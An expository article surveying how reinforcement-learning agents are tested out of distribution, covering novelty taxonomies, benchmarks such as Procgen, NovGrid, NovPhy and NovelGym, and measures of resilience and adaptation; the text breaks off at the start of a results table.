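# Testing reinforcement-learning agents in out-of-distribution situations

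## What makes a situation out of distribution for an agent

Out-of-distribution testing of reinforcement-learning agents means running a trained agent in conditions that its training did not contain and measuring what happens. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and board games, balance simulated robots and drive simulated cars. These agents often do well in the environments they learned in but badly once something there changes. Testing for this requires an exact description of what the training contained and what counts as a departure from it.

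### States, rewards and levels

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit that changes a gridworld, a simple environment of square cells, while an agent is learning in it. One of its worlds is a room of six by six cells with a locked door, two keys and a goal behind the door. Suppose one key is yellow and the other blue, and for a long time the yellow key opens the door. Then, without warning, the yellow key stops working and only the blue key opens the door.

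The room's state at each step describes where the agent stands, which key it holds, and whether the door is open. The agent picks an action, such as stepping forward or trying the door. The room then enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which in this example comes only from reaching the goal. An episode is one run from start to end, and the return is the total reward in that episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

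The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple:

M = (S, A, R, T, p)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking a in s, and p(s₀) is the probability that an episode starts in s₀. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, usually with later rewards counting for less.

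The agent often receives only an observation of the full state, such as a camera image or the few cells around the agent. The model then also includes a set O of possible observations and a function φ that turns a state into an observation.

The change in the key room affects only T, and only where the agent holds a key and tries the door. The states, actions, reward and starting positions stay the same.

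So far the tuple describes a single world, but training often covers many, such as mazes with different walls or robots with different loads. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls the open choices in such a family its free parameters. Fixing all of them gives a level, which is one fully specified version of the environment. Kirk and colleagues combine the free parameters into a single variable c, the context, which stays constant within an episode but can change between episodes. A Markov decision process with a context and a probability p(c) for each value is a contextual Markov decision process. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses this definition and notes that policies trained with deep networks tend to overfit to their context values. For the key room, the context might consist of the positions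 of the two keys, the position of the goal, and the colour of the key that works.

This makes "training distribution" a precise term. It is a probability distribution over levels, stating which levels the agent met and how often. A test uses a second distribution over the same family. If J(π, q) is the expected return of policy π when levels come from distribution q, the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = J(π, q_train) − J(π, q_test)

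A policy that acts at random in both the training and test environments also has a generalization gap of about zero, so the gap means little without the test score.

A level can be new to an agent and still come from its training distribution. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, a program builds each level from a random seed. Researchers usually train the agent on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range of seeds. Nearly every test level is new to the agent but comes from the same generator as the 200, so Kirk and colleagues treat this as a test within one distribution. An agent that fails it has memorised its training levels. A real workshop, however, is out of distribution for a robot policy trained in a simulator, because no seed would have made the simulator produce that workshop.

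The boundary between in and out of distribution can be unclear. A level that the generator produces once in ten million episodes is formally in distribution, but to an agent trained on one million episodes it is probably as new as an out-of-distribution level. The key room is clearly out of distribution, because a working blue key had probability zero in training.

### Inside the range, between the ranges, beyond them

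Testers who can set the parameters can also say how a test level differs from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues give an example with two parameters, friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a chart of friction against gravity, the training levels form an L.

A test level on the L, such as friction 0.7 with gravity 1, is interpolation: the exact value may be new, but it lies inside what the agent practised. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a recombination, or in the survey's term combinatorial interpolation. The agent has met each value, never the two together. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie beyond anything in training. (The survey also defines the middle case through the convex hull of the training set, the smallest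 region without dents that contains it. Its own example of 0.5 and 0.5 falls outside that hull, so the definition by separately familiar values is the safer one to use.)

How hard each kind is depends on whether the parameter is ordered, like gravity, or unordered, like key colour. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered parameter to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered parameter, then extrapolation along an ordered one. They expect categories absent from training to be hardest, because an agent can't interpolate or extrapolate from yellow to blue. They see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly without prior knowledge or some way of adapting as it encounters them.

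The blue key belongs in that hardest group. If it had worked in some small training rooms, but only the yellow key had worked in large ones, a large room with a working blue key would be a recombination. An agent that had learned to try the other key when the first one fails would then have a fair chance. The same test room can therefore be much harder for one agent than for another, depending on how each was trained. If the yellow key always worked in training, an agent's failure with the blue key is weak evidence that the learning method is bad, because nothing in that training rewarded trying a second key.

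### Actions decide what comes next

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that, unlike an image classifier, a policy helps to produce its own future inputs, because each action alters the next state.

In the key room, the first few steps after the switch look normal. The agent fetches the yellow key, walks to the door and tries it, but the door stays shut. This never happened in training once the policy had settled. The policy therefore has little or no guidance on what to do next, so its next action may be a poor one and may lead to even less familiar situations, all because one rule changed.

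In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) define a shift as a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the one that sets the starting state or the one that determines how the environment changes from one step to the next. They treat a change in which states the agent visits as a consequence, not as a shift itself. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule make every step look different without causing a shift, but a shift occurs if they begin to move two cells per step.

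An agent can reach unfamiliar situations even when the rules of its world have not changed. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort an environment's states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, off-policy states are those some other policy would reach, and unreachable states are valid states that no policy leads to from the usual start. For example, in a grid where every action moves the agent rightward, the agent can never enter the upper left corner, although it could reach the goal from there. They then tested an unreachable state in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns reward for tracing line segments. They filled in one segment before the start, which left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its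 reward fell by a factor of ten.

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested agents systematically in states that other agents normally reach, rather than on a single altered board that is unreachable. They trained 160 agents on four simulated walking robots. They let one agent control a robot for a while, kept only its high-scoring runs, and handed the robot to a different agent mid-stride. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot that is hard to balance, agents trained with the common algorithm PPO had a normal failure rate of 3.9 percent. When they took over from other PPO agents, which differed only in their training's random seed, they failed from 81.6 percent of the handover states. For agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.92 to 38 percent.

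The handover states were recoverable, since the agents that had produced them rarely fell when they continued. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six Humanoid agents visited, the six sets barely overlapped. Each agent had learned its own posture for keeping its balance and could not return to it from another agent's. The effect depends on the body. On Ant, which has four legs and seldom topples, PPO agents failed from only about 3 to 4 percent of other agents' states.

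A single push can be enough to put an agent out of distribution. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents in a corridor where the floor at the entrance, grass or sand, indicates which way to turn at the far end. Both turned correctly almost every time. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway down the corridor. The agent with an internal memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without one, the probability fell from 0.990 to 0.107 after a grass cue. That agent had been relying on which wall it was walking along to determine which way to turn, so the push led it to turn the wrong way.

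"Out of distribution" can therefore describe either a level that training did not include or a situation within a familiar level that the agent never encountered. Testing an agent on a new level is one of the most reliable ways to put it in new situations.

### Performing, noticing and recovering

After changing something, a tester can ask whether the agent still performs well, whether it detects the change, and whether it recovers if allowed to keep learning. These questions need different measurements, and a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

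A zero-shot test measures how well the agent performs in new conditions without further training. Kirk and colleagues still allow a policy with a memory to adjust within an episode, for example by trying the blue key after the yellow one has failed, but it may not carry anything over to the next episode.

In an adaptation test, the agent keeps learning after the situation changes. Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent in the key room for 500,000 steps and then switched the keys. Its score dropped to 0.05, where an agent acting at random scores 0. After one more episode of learning, it scored 0.22. It took about 300,000 further steps to level off at 0.8, lower than before the switch. An average over the whole period would hide the difference between the sudden drop and the slow recovery, which is a good reason to report the two separately, as Wibowo and colleagues do.

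An agent can also perform well without noticing that its environment has changed. If the door had stopped needing a key, instead of switching to the blue one, the agent would still fetch the yellow key, walk through and collect its reward, without ever finding the shorter route.

Some changes do not show up in what the agent observes, at least at first. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. After the change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. The first image still shows the agent on the left 70 percent of the time, so counting first images cannot reveal the change. The difference appears once the agent moves, because the mirrored image shifts in the opposite direction.

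False alarms also occur in situations that the agent can handle. Lan and colleagues examined the SAC agents' estimates of future reward. On Humanoid, these averaged about 590 in an agent's own states. In states taken over from other SAC agents, they averaged 103 when the agent went on to fall and 305 when it stayed up. The estimates therefore give some warning of a fall, but they varied widely and were also far below normal in situations that the agent handled well.

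### What a test on the training levels leaves out

For years, reinforcement-learning researchers commonly evaluated policies in exactly the same environment used for training. Kirk and colleagues note that this was the practice on the standard benchmarks, Atari games and MuJoCo's simulated robots, and that researchers who train classifiers would not accept it. When the training and test levels are identical, the generalisation gap is zero by definition, whatever the policy has learned. Witty and colleagues call this kind of success "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation.

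Déletang and colleagues show that testing an agent only in situations like those it trained on can hide a failure to generalize. They trained one agent to collect a reward placed anywhere in a room and another with the reward always in the southern part. When they tested both with the reward in the south, the agents succeeded with similar probabilities, 0.988 and 0.965. When they moved the reward to the north, the first agent stayed at 0.985 and the second dropped to 0.230.

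Agents can do worse in changed conditions even when the change makes the task easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simplified Atari games. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle instead of from the ball. The researchers froze the opponent whenever the ball travelled toward the agent, which should not affect a player who watches the ball. Agents that had relied on the opponent's paddle played worse. Across variations of 17 games, every type of agent tested lost a significant part of its score, although one type, IMPALA, stayed above the human reference level on average. People who had practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes adapted to the variations far better than the agents did.

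## The kinds of novelty a test should cover

A novelty is a change to the environment that the agent did not encounter in training. An agent can cope with one kind of novelty and fail on another, so a tester who tries only one kind learns little about the others. Several research groups have classified novelties in ways that help testers plan broader tests. These classifications use different criteria, so a change that fits one category in one scheme can fit two categories or none in another.

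### What the agent senses and how the world works

The simplest division is into two kinds, which Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call sensory and semantic anomalies in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. A sensory anomaly, or more plainly an observation change, alters what the agent senses but not how the world works, as camera noise does. A semantic anomaly, or more plainly a dynamics change, alters the transition function, as a different strength of gravity does. The original terms come from research on classifiers, where a sensory shift changes the inputs and a semantic shift changes the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues use the transition function instead.

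The same disturbance can be of either kind, depending on where it enters. In one set of test environments, Nasvytis and colleagues add noise to each observation, which corrupts what the agent observes but not the underlying state. In another set, they add the same type of noise to the state before the simulator computes the next step, which changes what happens in the environment itself.

The effect of noise can depend heavily on where it enters. Wibowo and colleagues discuss results from the benchmark Robust Gymnasium for a PPO agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Without noise, the agent's return was 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced it to 901 when added to the observations, but only to 3,790 when added to the actions. Action noise is a dynamics change because the simulator adds it after the agent has chosen an action. These figures are weak evidence that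 observation changes are generally harder for agents to handle, because two disturbances with the same standard deviation aren't necessarily equally strong.

A test plan needs more than two kinds of novelty. Wibowo and colleagues also examined results on Adroit, a simulated robot hand, for policies that work from camera images. Policies trained with two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, succeeded about 86 and 89 percent of the time in the original scene. After a strong change of colours and textures, PIE-G succeeded 60 percent of the time and SGQN 32 percent. After a large change to the camera's position and angle, PIE-G succeeded 16 percent of the time and SGQN 51 percent. Both are observation changes, since neither alters the physics, but the two methods ranked in opposite order on them.

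Wibowo and colleagues therefore divide the interaction into five parts that can change separately, and they tested one change to each in a gridworld of 30 by 30 cells:

- the starting state: the agent began on the right side instead of the bottom;
- the observation mechanism: the agent's view of nearby cells shifted by one cell in both directions;
- the dynamics: obstacles that had stood still moved one cell per step;
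- the reward: the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, the reward for the goal also fell from 10 to 1, and each move cost more;
- the implementation of the policy: the program rounded the network's outputs before it picked an action, as might happen on cheaper hardware.

The agents kept learning after the change. Agents trained with the algorithm DQN recovered better from the moving obstacles than from any of the other four changes. The same change did the most harm to PPO agents, which recovered little. Ranking the two algorithms on that change alone would be a poor guide to how they rank on the other four.

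This scheme also separates the two changes to the robot hand's scene. Wibowo and colleagues count repainting a table as a change of starting state, because its colour is part of the scene when an episode begins. Moving the camera changes the observation mechanism, and lights that move during the episode count as a change of dynamics. Calling all of these "visual changes" would hide the difference between PIE-G and SGQN.

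### Novel to the world, to the sensors or to the agent

A change can also be real without being visible, or visible without being real. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, therefore ask where the novelty appears. They start from E, the set of all world states the agent has been through so far. A new world state w′ is a world novelty if it differs enough from every one of them:

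min D(w, w′) > δ, over all w in E

The tester chooses D, which measures how different two states are for the purposes of the task, and the threshold δ. An observation novelty satisfies the same condition with a D that compares only sensor readings. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match its input to any situation it recognises, or assigns the input to a special state for unfamiliar input.

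A change can belong to all three types at once, which Boult and colleagues call unanimous novelty. Changes that belong to only some of the types are often more useful to a tester. A second cart is an imperceptible novelty if it stays out of the agent's sight and affects nothing the agent can sense. A transmission glitch that corrupts the image of an unchanged scene produces a faux novelty. An ignored novelty is one that the agent does not register as new. An ordinary policy has no internal state that marks anything as new, so it ignores every novelty in this sense, though it may still perform well.

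Boult and colleagues tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They built a near-optimal controller that simulates each push one step ahead, and then gave it the wrong physics. Within a reasonable range, wrong values for gravity, pole length or the strength of a push did not affect its performance. A constant sideways force on the cart, like a steady wind, did reduce its performance. The wind changes which push is right, whereas moderately stronger gravity mostly does not.

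Gravity is easy to change in a simulator, but a CartPole agent that survives a moderate change may never have needed to behave differently. Boult and colleagues call such a harmless change a managed novelty. It is useful for checking whether an agent notices changes, but surviving it is weak evidence that the agent can deal with them.

Other changes can make a test unfair because the agent cannot observe them. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, give the example of a cart that changes colour while the agent receives only positions and velocities. The agent cannot earn any marks the test awards for detecting the new colour. The paper classes this as a nuisance novelty, a change whose harm differs greatly depending on whether it is judged from the state of the world or from what the agent perceives.

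### The eight levels of the SAIL-ON programme

The classifications so far don't cover what has changed in the world. One that does came from *SAIL-ON*, a programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, which wanted AI systems that can handle the shifting conditions troops face. The programme's call for proposals defined novelty as anything that violates an assumption in an agent's model of the external world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls this a good definition that covers a very broad range. A working group within the programme later divided novelty into eight levels.

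*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes one example of each level of novelty in a version of Angry Birds, a game where the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The normal game already contains an external agent called Air Turbulence, which pushes passing objects upward.

| Level | What is new | Example in NovPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing without goals, or one of its properties | A pig or block has a new colour |
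| Agents | Something with goals, other than the agent under test | A fan blows objects to the right |
| Actions | How another agent behaves | Air Turbulence pushes upward harder |
| Relations | A fixed relation between several things | The slingshot stands on the right, not the left |
| Interactions | How several things affect one another | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract other objects |
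| Environments | A condition that doesn't depend on any particular thing | Gravity pulls upward |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to do | Air Turbulence pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | A series of changes that no agent causes on purpose | A storm starts after the first bird dies |

Some teams in the programme built novelties and others built agents to face them. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the teams also graded the novelties within each level as easy, medium or hard. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) show how this could work for a simulated fighter jet that must avoid missiles. The missiles' average range rises to 50 kilometres in the easy version, 55 in the medium and 60 in the hard.

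Gamage and colleagues combined each of their eight novelties with five physical tasks, such as rolling an object or making one fall, which gave 40 pairs. An agent might handle upward gravity when it has to roll an object but not when it has to slide one, and a test with only one task wouldn't reveal that. They also designed every changed level so that the old solution fails and the agent has to deal with the novelty to succeed. This rules out harmless changes like the one to CartPole's gravity, but it also makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual shot no longer works. Human players adapted better and faster than the agents.

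### Where the levels overlap

The working group meant the eight levels to be mutually exclusive, but in practice they overlap. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some novelties fit more than one level and assign each to the level that fits best. In their scenario, a missile launcher that becomes mobile counts as an action novelty, but one that also moves toward the jet counts as an interaction novelty. A sensor that breaks and sends nothing counts as a relation novelty, while one that sends false data counts as an interaction novelty. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* treats biased dice in Monopoly as a new class of object but notes that it is unclear whether they are one.

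Papers also number the levels differently. Chadwick and colleagues list relations as level 4 and interactions as level 5, and Gamage and colleagues do the reverse. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) use only three of the levels for their Monopoly agent and number them 1 to 3. A report that an agent "handles level 4 novelties" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the level. The sixth level's name has also changed, from "rules" to "environments".

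Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, attribute the confusion to the informal definitions, which different groups applied by different standards. They propose a formal language that describes an environment in two parts. The domain lists the types of object, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the events and processes that happen without anyone acting. The scenario generator draws the starting situations and contains the rule for scoring performance. A novelty is a list of edits to this description. R-transformations edit the domain, and the paper defines 30 of them, such as adding an action or changing the probability of an event. T-transformations edit the scenario generator.

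Each of the eight levels becomes a yes-or-no test on the edits. For example, suppose a jolt of gravity in CartPole tilts every pole once every 20 time units. Nothing an agent does can affect when this happens, so it is an environment novelty. Now suppose a patch of strong gravity travels along the track and pulls only on moving carts. This is an event novelty, because it depends partly on outside conditions and partly on something an agent controls.

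The formal tests make classification repeatable, but one change can still fit more than one category. For example, Molineaux and colleagues present a new rule that sets a minimum distance between carts and blocks as a relation novelty, but it also passes their test for object novelty because it adds a property that involves blocks and limits what agents can do. They classify a change that makes every cart start near a block as an object novelty, whereas Gamage and colleagues classify moving the slingshot to the other side as a relation novelty. A change passes the test for goal novelty only if it introduces a new scoring rule. If a programmer makes Air Turbulence push downward by editing its force and leaves the scoring alone, the change would probably be an action novelty under the formal tests, whereas NovPhy lists it as a new goal.

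Molineaux and colleagues accept part of this. They report that a novelty's level has sometimes changed depending on how someone described the environment. A tester can reduce the problem by publishing the edit, such as "the door now requires the blue key", along with the label.

Boult and colleagues define a state as novel relative to an agent and its history. Molineaux and colleagues object that, under this definition, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. They instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agents have visited them. Their definition is more practical for building a test because it lets every agent face the same change. Interpreting a failure still requires knowing the agent's history, since the difficulty of a test depends on what the agent has practised.

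### What the change does to the best solution

None of these schemes distinguishes a change that blocks the agent's route from one that opens a better route. Balloch and colleagues include this in the classification behind NovGrid, which has three dimensions. The first is whether the change concerns an object or the way an action works. The second is whether it concerns a property of one thing or a relation between several. The third is its effect on the best solution:

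- A barrier makes the best solution longer. For example, the door now needs two keys instead of one, or the agent's moves sometimes fail at random.
- A shortcut makes the best solution shorter. Lava that used to end the episode becomes harmless, or the agent can pick up objects from two cells away.
- A delta leaves the length of the best solution the same but requires different behaviour, as when the blue key replaces the yellow one.

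Balloch and colleagues cover the twelve combinations with eleven example novelties. Changing a door's lock covers two combinations, because locking an unlocked door counts as a barrier and unlocking a locked one counts as a shortcut.

Shortcuts are easy to neglect because an agent that misses one still gets as much reward as before, like the agent that keeps fetching a key it no longer needs. Chadwick and colleagues leave helpful changes out of their military scenario because they consider them unimportant. This seems a mistake for an adaptation test, since missing a shortcut is also a failure to adapt. Testers can detect this failure only by comparing the agent's performance with the new best solution.

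The third dimension depends on both the level and the change. Swapping the keys is a delta if the blue key is about as close as the yellow one, but a barrier if the blue key is at the far end of the room. A tester who wants a balanced set should therefore work out the best solution before and after the change in each level, rather than rely on the name of the novelty.

### When the change comes

Wibowo and colleagues also classify changes by when they happen: between training and testing, while the agent is running and learning, or both. Balloch and colleagues define novelty as a sudden change. Gamage and colleagues likewise switch from normal to changed levels at one point in a trial and never switch back. Many real changes are not sudden and permanent like this. The SAIL-ON guidance that Molineaux and colleagues quote gives the example of wind that blows in only part of a space and rises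 and falls in strength.

Nasvytis and colleagues point out a gap in earlier tests for detecting novelty. Those tests used either noise that was independent at every step or a constant change such as different gravity. A smudge on a robot's camera is neither, because it distorts each image in much the same way as the one before. To imitate this, they generate noise that carries over from step to step:

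Y(t) = φ · Y(t − 1) + ε(t)

Y(t) is the noise at step t, ε(t) is a fresh random number, and φ sets how much of the previous noise remains. When φ is 0, the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. When φ is 0.95, a value they use for illustration, a disturbance takes about 14 steps to fade by half. They also use a version in which each value depends on the one two steps earlier.

If ε has the same spread in both settings, the noise with φ at 0.95 eventually has about 3.2 times the spread of the independent noise. Unless the tester scales it down, an agent may do worse because the noise is larger rather than because it persists.

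None of these schemes has a separate category for gradual change, though one is easy to add. A motor could lose 20 percent of its strength overnight or 1 percent a day over three weeks. The robot ends up nearly the same in both cases, but in the slow case an agent that keeps learning has much more time to adjust, and there is no large jump for a monitoring program to detect.

### Three changes under every scheme

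Upward gravity in NovPhy causes the least disagreement. It is a dynamics change for both Nasvytis and Wibowo and their colleagues, and it belongs to the environments level in SAIL-ON. Boult and colleagues would call it a world novelty, and also an observation novelty once something moves. It fits NovGrid's dimensions less well because gravity is neither an object nor an action, although it alters the result of every shot. It can act as a barrier or a shortcut depending on the level, since objects can now roll up ramps.

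The switch from the yellow key to the blue one is also a dynamics change and a world novelty, but it becomes an observation novelty only when the agent tries the door. Balloch and colleagues classify the switch as an object novelty, a relation between several things, and a delta. In SAIL-ON, it fits the relations level if "this key opens this door" is seen as a fixed fact, and the interactions level if the focus is on what happens when the key is used on the lock.

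The schemes differ most in how they classify a smudge on the camera lens. Nasvytis and colleagues would class it as an observation change, and Wibowo and colleagues as a change in the observation mechanism. Boult and colleagues would call it a faux novelty, unless the tester counts the lens as part of the world. None of the eight SAIL-ON levels is meant for it, though the way Chadwick and colleagues treat a sensor that sends false data would put it under interactions. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language cannot express it, because the language doesn't describe what an agent can observe. Balloch and colleagues count sensors as part of the environment, but none of their eleven examples changes one. A tester could therefore work through all eight levels or all of NovGrid's combinations without disturbing the agent's sensors.

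### What the schemes leave out

The most important omission is a change to the agent's own goal. Balloch and colleagues keep the goal, the reward, the number of actions, and the size and shape of the observations fixed. The goals level in SAIL-ON mainly concerns other agents, and Chadwick and colleagues argue that changing the tested agent's goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. SAIL-ON's guidance allowed an exception when a teammate announces a new goal.

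Wibowo and colleagues do include the reward, but changing it is informative only in tests where the agent can keep learning or its observations contain the goal. In a zero-shot test, a policy that doesn't observe its reward will act as before when the reward changes, so any drop in its return comes from the new scoring.

Dividing novelty into observation and dynamics changes leaves out unusual starting states. When one agent took over a walking robot from another, the sensors and physics stayed the same, yet many of the Humanoid agents fell. Only the scheme by Wibowo and colleagues includes faults in how a computer runs the policy, and they found no tests of such faults among the published studies they mapped.

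A tester can combine the schemes into a checklist. No test needs every combination, but if a test covers only one case from a row, its results don't support conclusions about the other cases in that row.

| Question | Cases to include | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the interaction changes? | Starting state; observations; dynamics; reward; running of the policy | New start position; moved camera; moving obstacles; lower penalty; rounded outputs |
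| What in the world changes? | Objects; agents; actions; relations; interactions; environments; goals; events | See the NovPhy examples above |
| How many things does it involve? | One; a relation between several | A door locks; a different key opens it |
| What happens to the best solution? | Longer; shorter; same length but different | Two keys needed; no key needed; other key needed |
| Can the agent sense the change? | At once; only after acting; never | New colour in the image; dead key; hidden cart |
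| Must the agent act differently? | Yes; no, as a comparison | Wind on the cart; slightly stronger gravity |
| When does it happen? | Before the test; suddenly during it; gradually; on and off | New simulator setting; key switch; worn motor; gusts of wind |
| If it is noise, does it persist? | Independent at each step; carried over | Random flicker; smudged lens |
| How large is it? | Easy; medium; hard | Missile range of 50, 55 or 60 kilometres |

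## Changing a known environment under controlled conditions

The simplest out-of-distribution test changes one specified feature of an agent's training environment and keeps the rest the same. If the agent's score falls, the tester knows the cause, or at least where to look for it. The change can be to the set of levels, a parameter value, a rule of the environment or the agent's starting state.

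### New levels from the same generator

The mildest version changes only the level seeds, which mainly reveals memorisation. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses Procgen's usual split, with the first 200 levels of each game for training and all later levels for testing.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that PPO agents generalized poorly in Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must get past locks to reach a gem. Agents trained on 200 levels completed about 29 percent of the held-out levels, while an agent acting at random completed about 32 percent. A longer training run, with more copies of the game in parallel, raised the average return on the training levels from 4.42 to 6.94 out of 10, but the return on the held-out levels stayed near 3.

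The tester also has to keep constant how the agent chooses actions from its policy. The test program can either sample from the policy's action probabilities or always take the most likely action. In Miner, another Procgen game, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when sampling, but 0.60 when always taking the most likely action, which is below the 1.17 from random play.

Different seeds can produce the same level. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on language models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Of the 124 distinct boards in one of their test sets, 104 were also among the boards available for training. They built a second test set of 1,024 boards with no exact copies of training boards, and every model they compared scored 4.7 to 7.9 percentage points lower on it.

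That loss is an imprecise measure of memorisation. To find the new boards, Chen and colleagues rejected 4,828 of 5,881 candidates as copies, which left mostly boards that the generator rarely produces and that may be harder. The second set also contained 728 rotated or mirrored versions of training boards.

### Values beyond the trained range

A tester can set a numerical parameter beyond its training range. In another Sokoban experiment, Chen and colleagues trained agents on six-by-six boards with one box and tested them on eight-by-eight boards with two. The success rate fell from about 80 percent to about 29 percent.

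This test both enlarges the board and adds a second box, so it can't show which change lowered performance. Separate test sets of large boards with one box and small boards with two boxes would help to distinguish the effects.

Testing several values of a setting, such as board size, would also show whether an agent gets gradually worse or fails abruptly at the first value it was not trained on. Experimenters need to check that the task is still possible at each value, since a two-box puzzle may take more moves than the time limit allows.

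### A rule that changes during a run

To study recovery as well as failure, a tester has to change the world while the agent is still learning. NovGrid does this with a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the environment. The underlying gridworld library, MiniGrid, builds a new grid at the start of every episode. The tester tells the wrapper which episode the change should start in, and from that episode on, the wrapper builds the changed world with a second function instead of the original one.

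To add a novelty, a programmer mainly has to write this second function, so the same change can work in many MiniGrid worlds. The agent gets no signal that anything has changed.

Balloch and colleagues built four measures into the toolkit:

- Resilience is the old policy's score in the changed world, before any further learning, minus the score of an agent that acts at random there.
- One-shot adaptive performance is the score after one episode of learning in the changed world.
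- Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent needs before its score levels off again.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the score at which it levels off, again relative to random play.

In the key room, for example, resilience was 0.05 and adaptive efficiency was about 300,000 steps.

Despite its name, resilience does not measure how far the score fell. An agent that scored 0.9 before the change and one that scored 0.3 can both have a resilience of 0.05, so a report should also give the earlier score. A shortcut makes random play more successful, which can lower an agent's resilience without affecting the agent.

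The 300,000 steps are also hard to judge without a comparison. A tester can get one by training a new agent from scratch in the changed room. If the new agent learns the room in the same number of steps, the earlier training didn't help after the switch.

The wording of a rule change is a poor guide to how much the change matters. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan used seven chess variants as controlled changes to the rules of chess. They gave game-playing programs different combinations of 11 strategic features and ran tournaments to estimate how much each feature contributed. Six of the 11 features had estimated contributions that were positive in some games and negative in others.

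### Worlds that planners can also enter

Some agents plan instead of learning by trial and error. They start with a written list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it has, and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. A test that gives agents only camera images would exclude them.

*NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, presents four crafting tasks that both planning and learning agents can attempt, with 12 possible changes. In the simplest task, the agent collects three sticks and three strings in a 10-by-10 grid and makes a bow at a crafting table. The planner receives a symbolic description of the world, while the learning agent receives distances from eight simulated laser beams and a list of what it carries.

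The planner reached its goal in every episode, although fences around objects raised the cost of its actions by 80 percent in the bow task. A new axe that doubled the yield from breaking things made little difference, and in some episodes the planner never used it.

The learning agent, trained with PPO, made the bow 92 percent of the time before any change. Goel and colleagues let it keep learning after each of three changes:

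- When touching the outer walls became fatal, its success fell to 0 and did not recover.
- When breaking an object yielded two items instead of one, success fell to 29 percent, although total reward went up. The reward scheme paid 10 points for collecting an ingredient and 50 for the bow, so the agent may have hoarded ingredients instead of finishing.
- When the effects of its actions were shuffled, success averaged 80 percent with a standard deviation of 40. Eight perfect trials and two complete failures would give exactly those figures. The shuffle was random in each trial, and some trials may have swapped only two actions, so this was not one controlled change but several of different sizes.

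The planner and the learner also faced different changes, which means that these results cannot rank them.

In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) corrected this by testing four agents on the same five changes. The task was to craft a pogo stick in 13 stages. Two agents used PPO alone, and two were hybrids that followed a plan and started learning with PPO only when an action in the plan failed. One agent of each type also received a curiosity bonus. Every agent first reached a 100 percent success rate through training or planning, then faced the change and kept learning until its score levelled off.

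NovelGym's measures include the drop from the earlier success rate, which NovGrid's resilience measure leaves out, and the change in how long a completed task takes. The table gives the number of steps that the two agents without the curiosity bonus needed to adapt, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Change | Hybrid | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|
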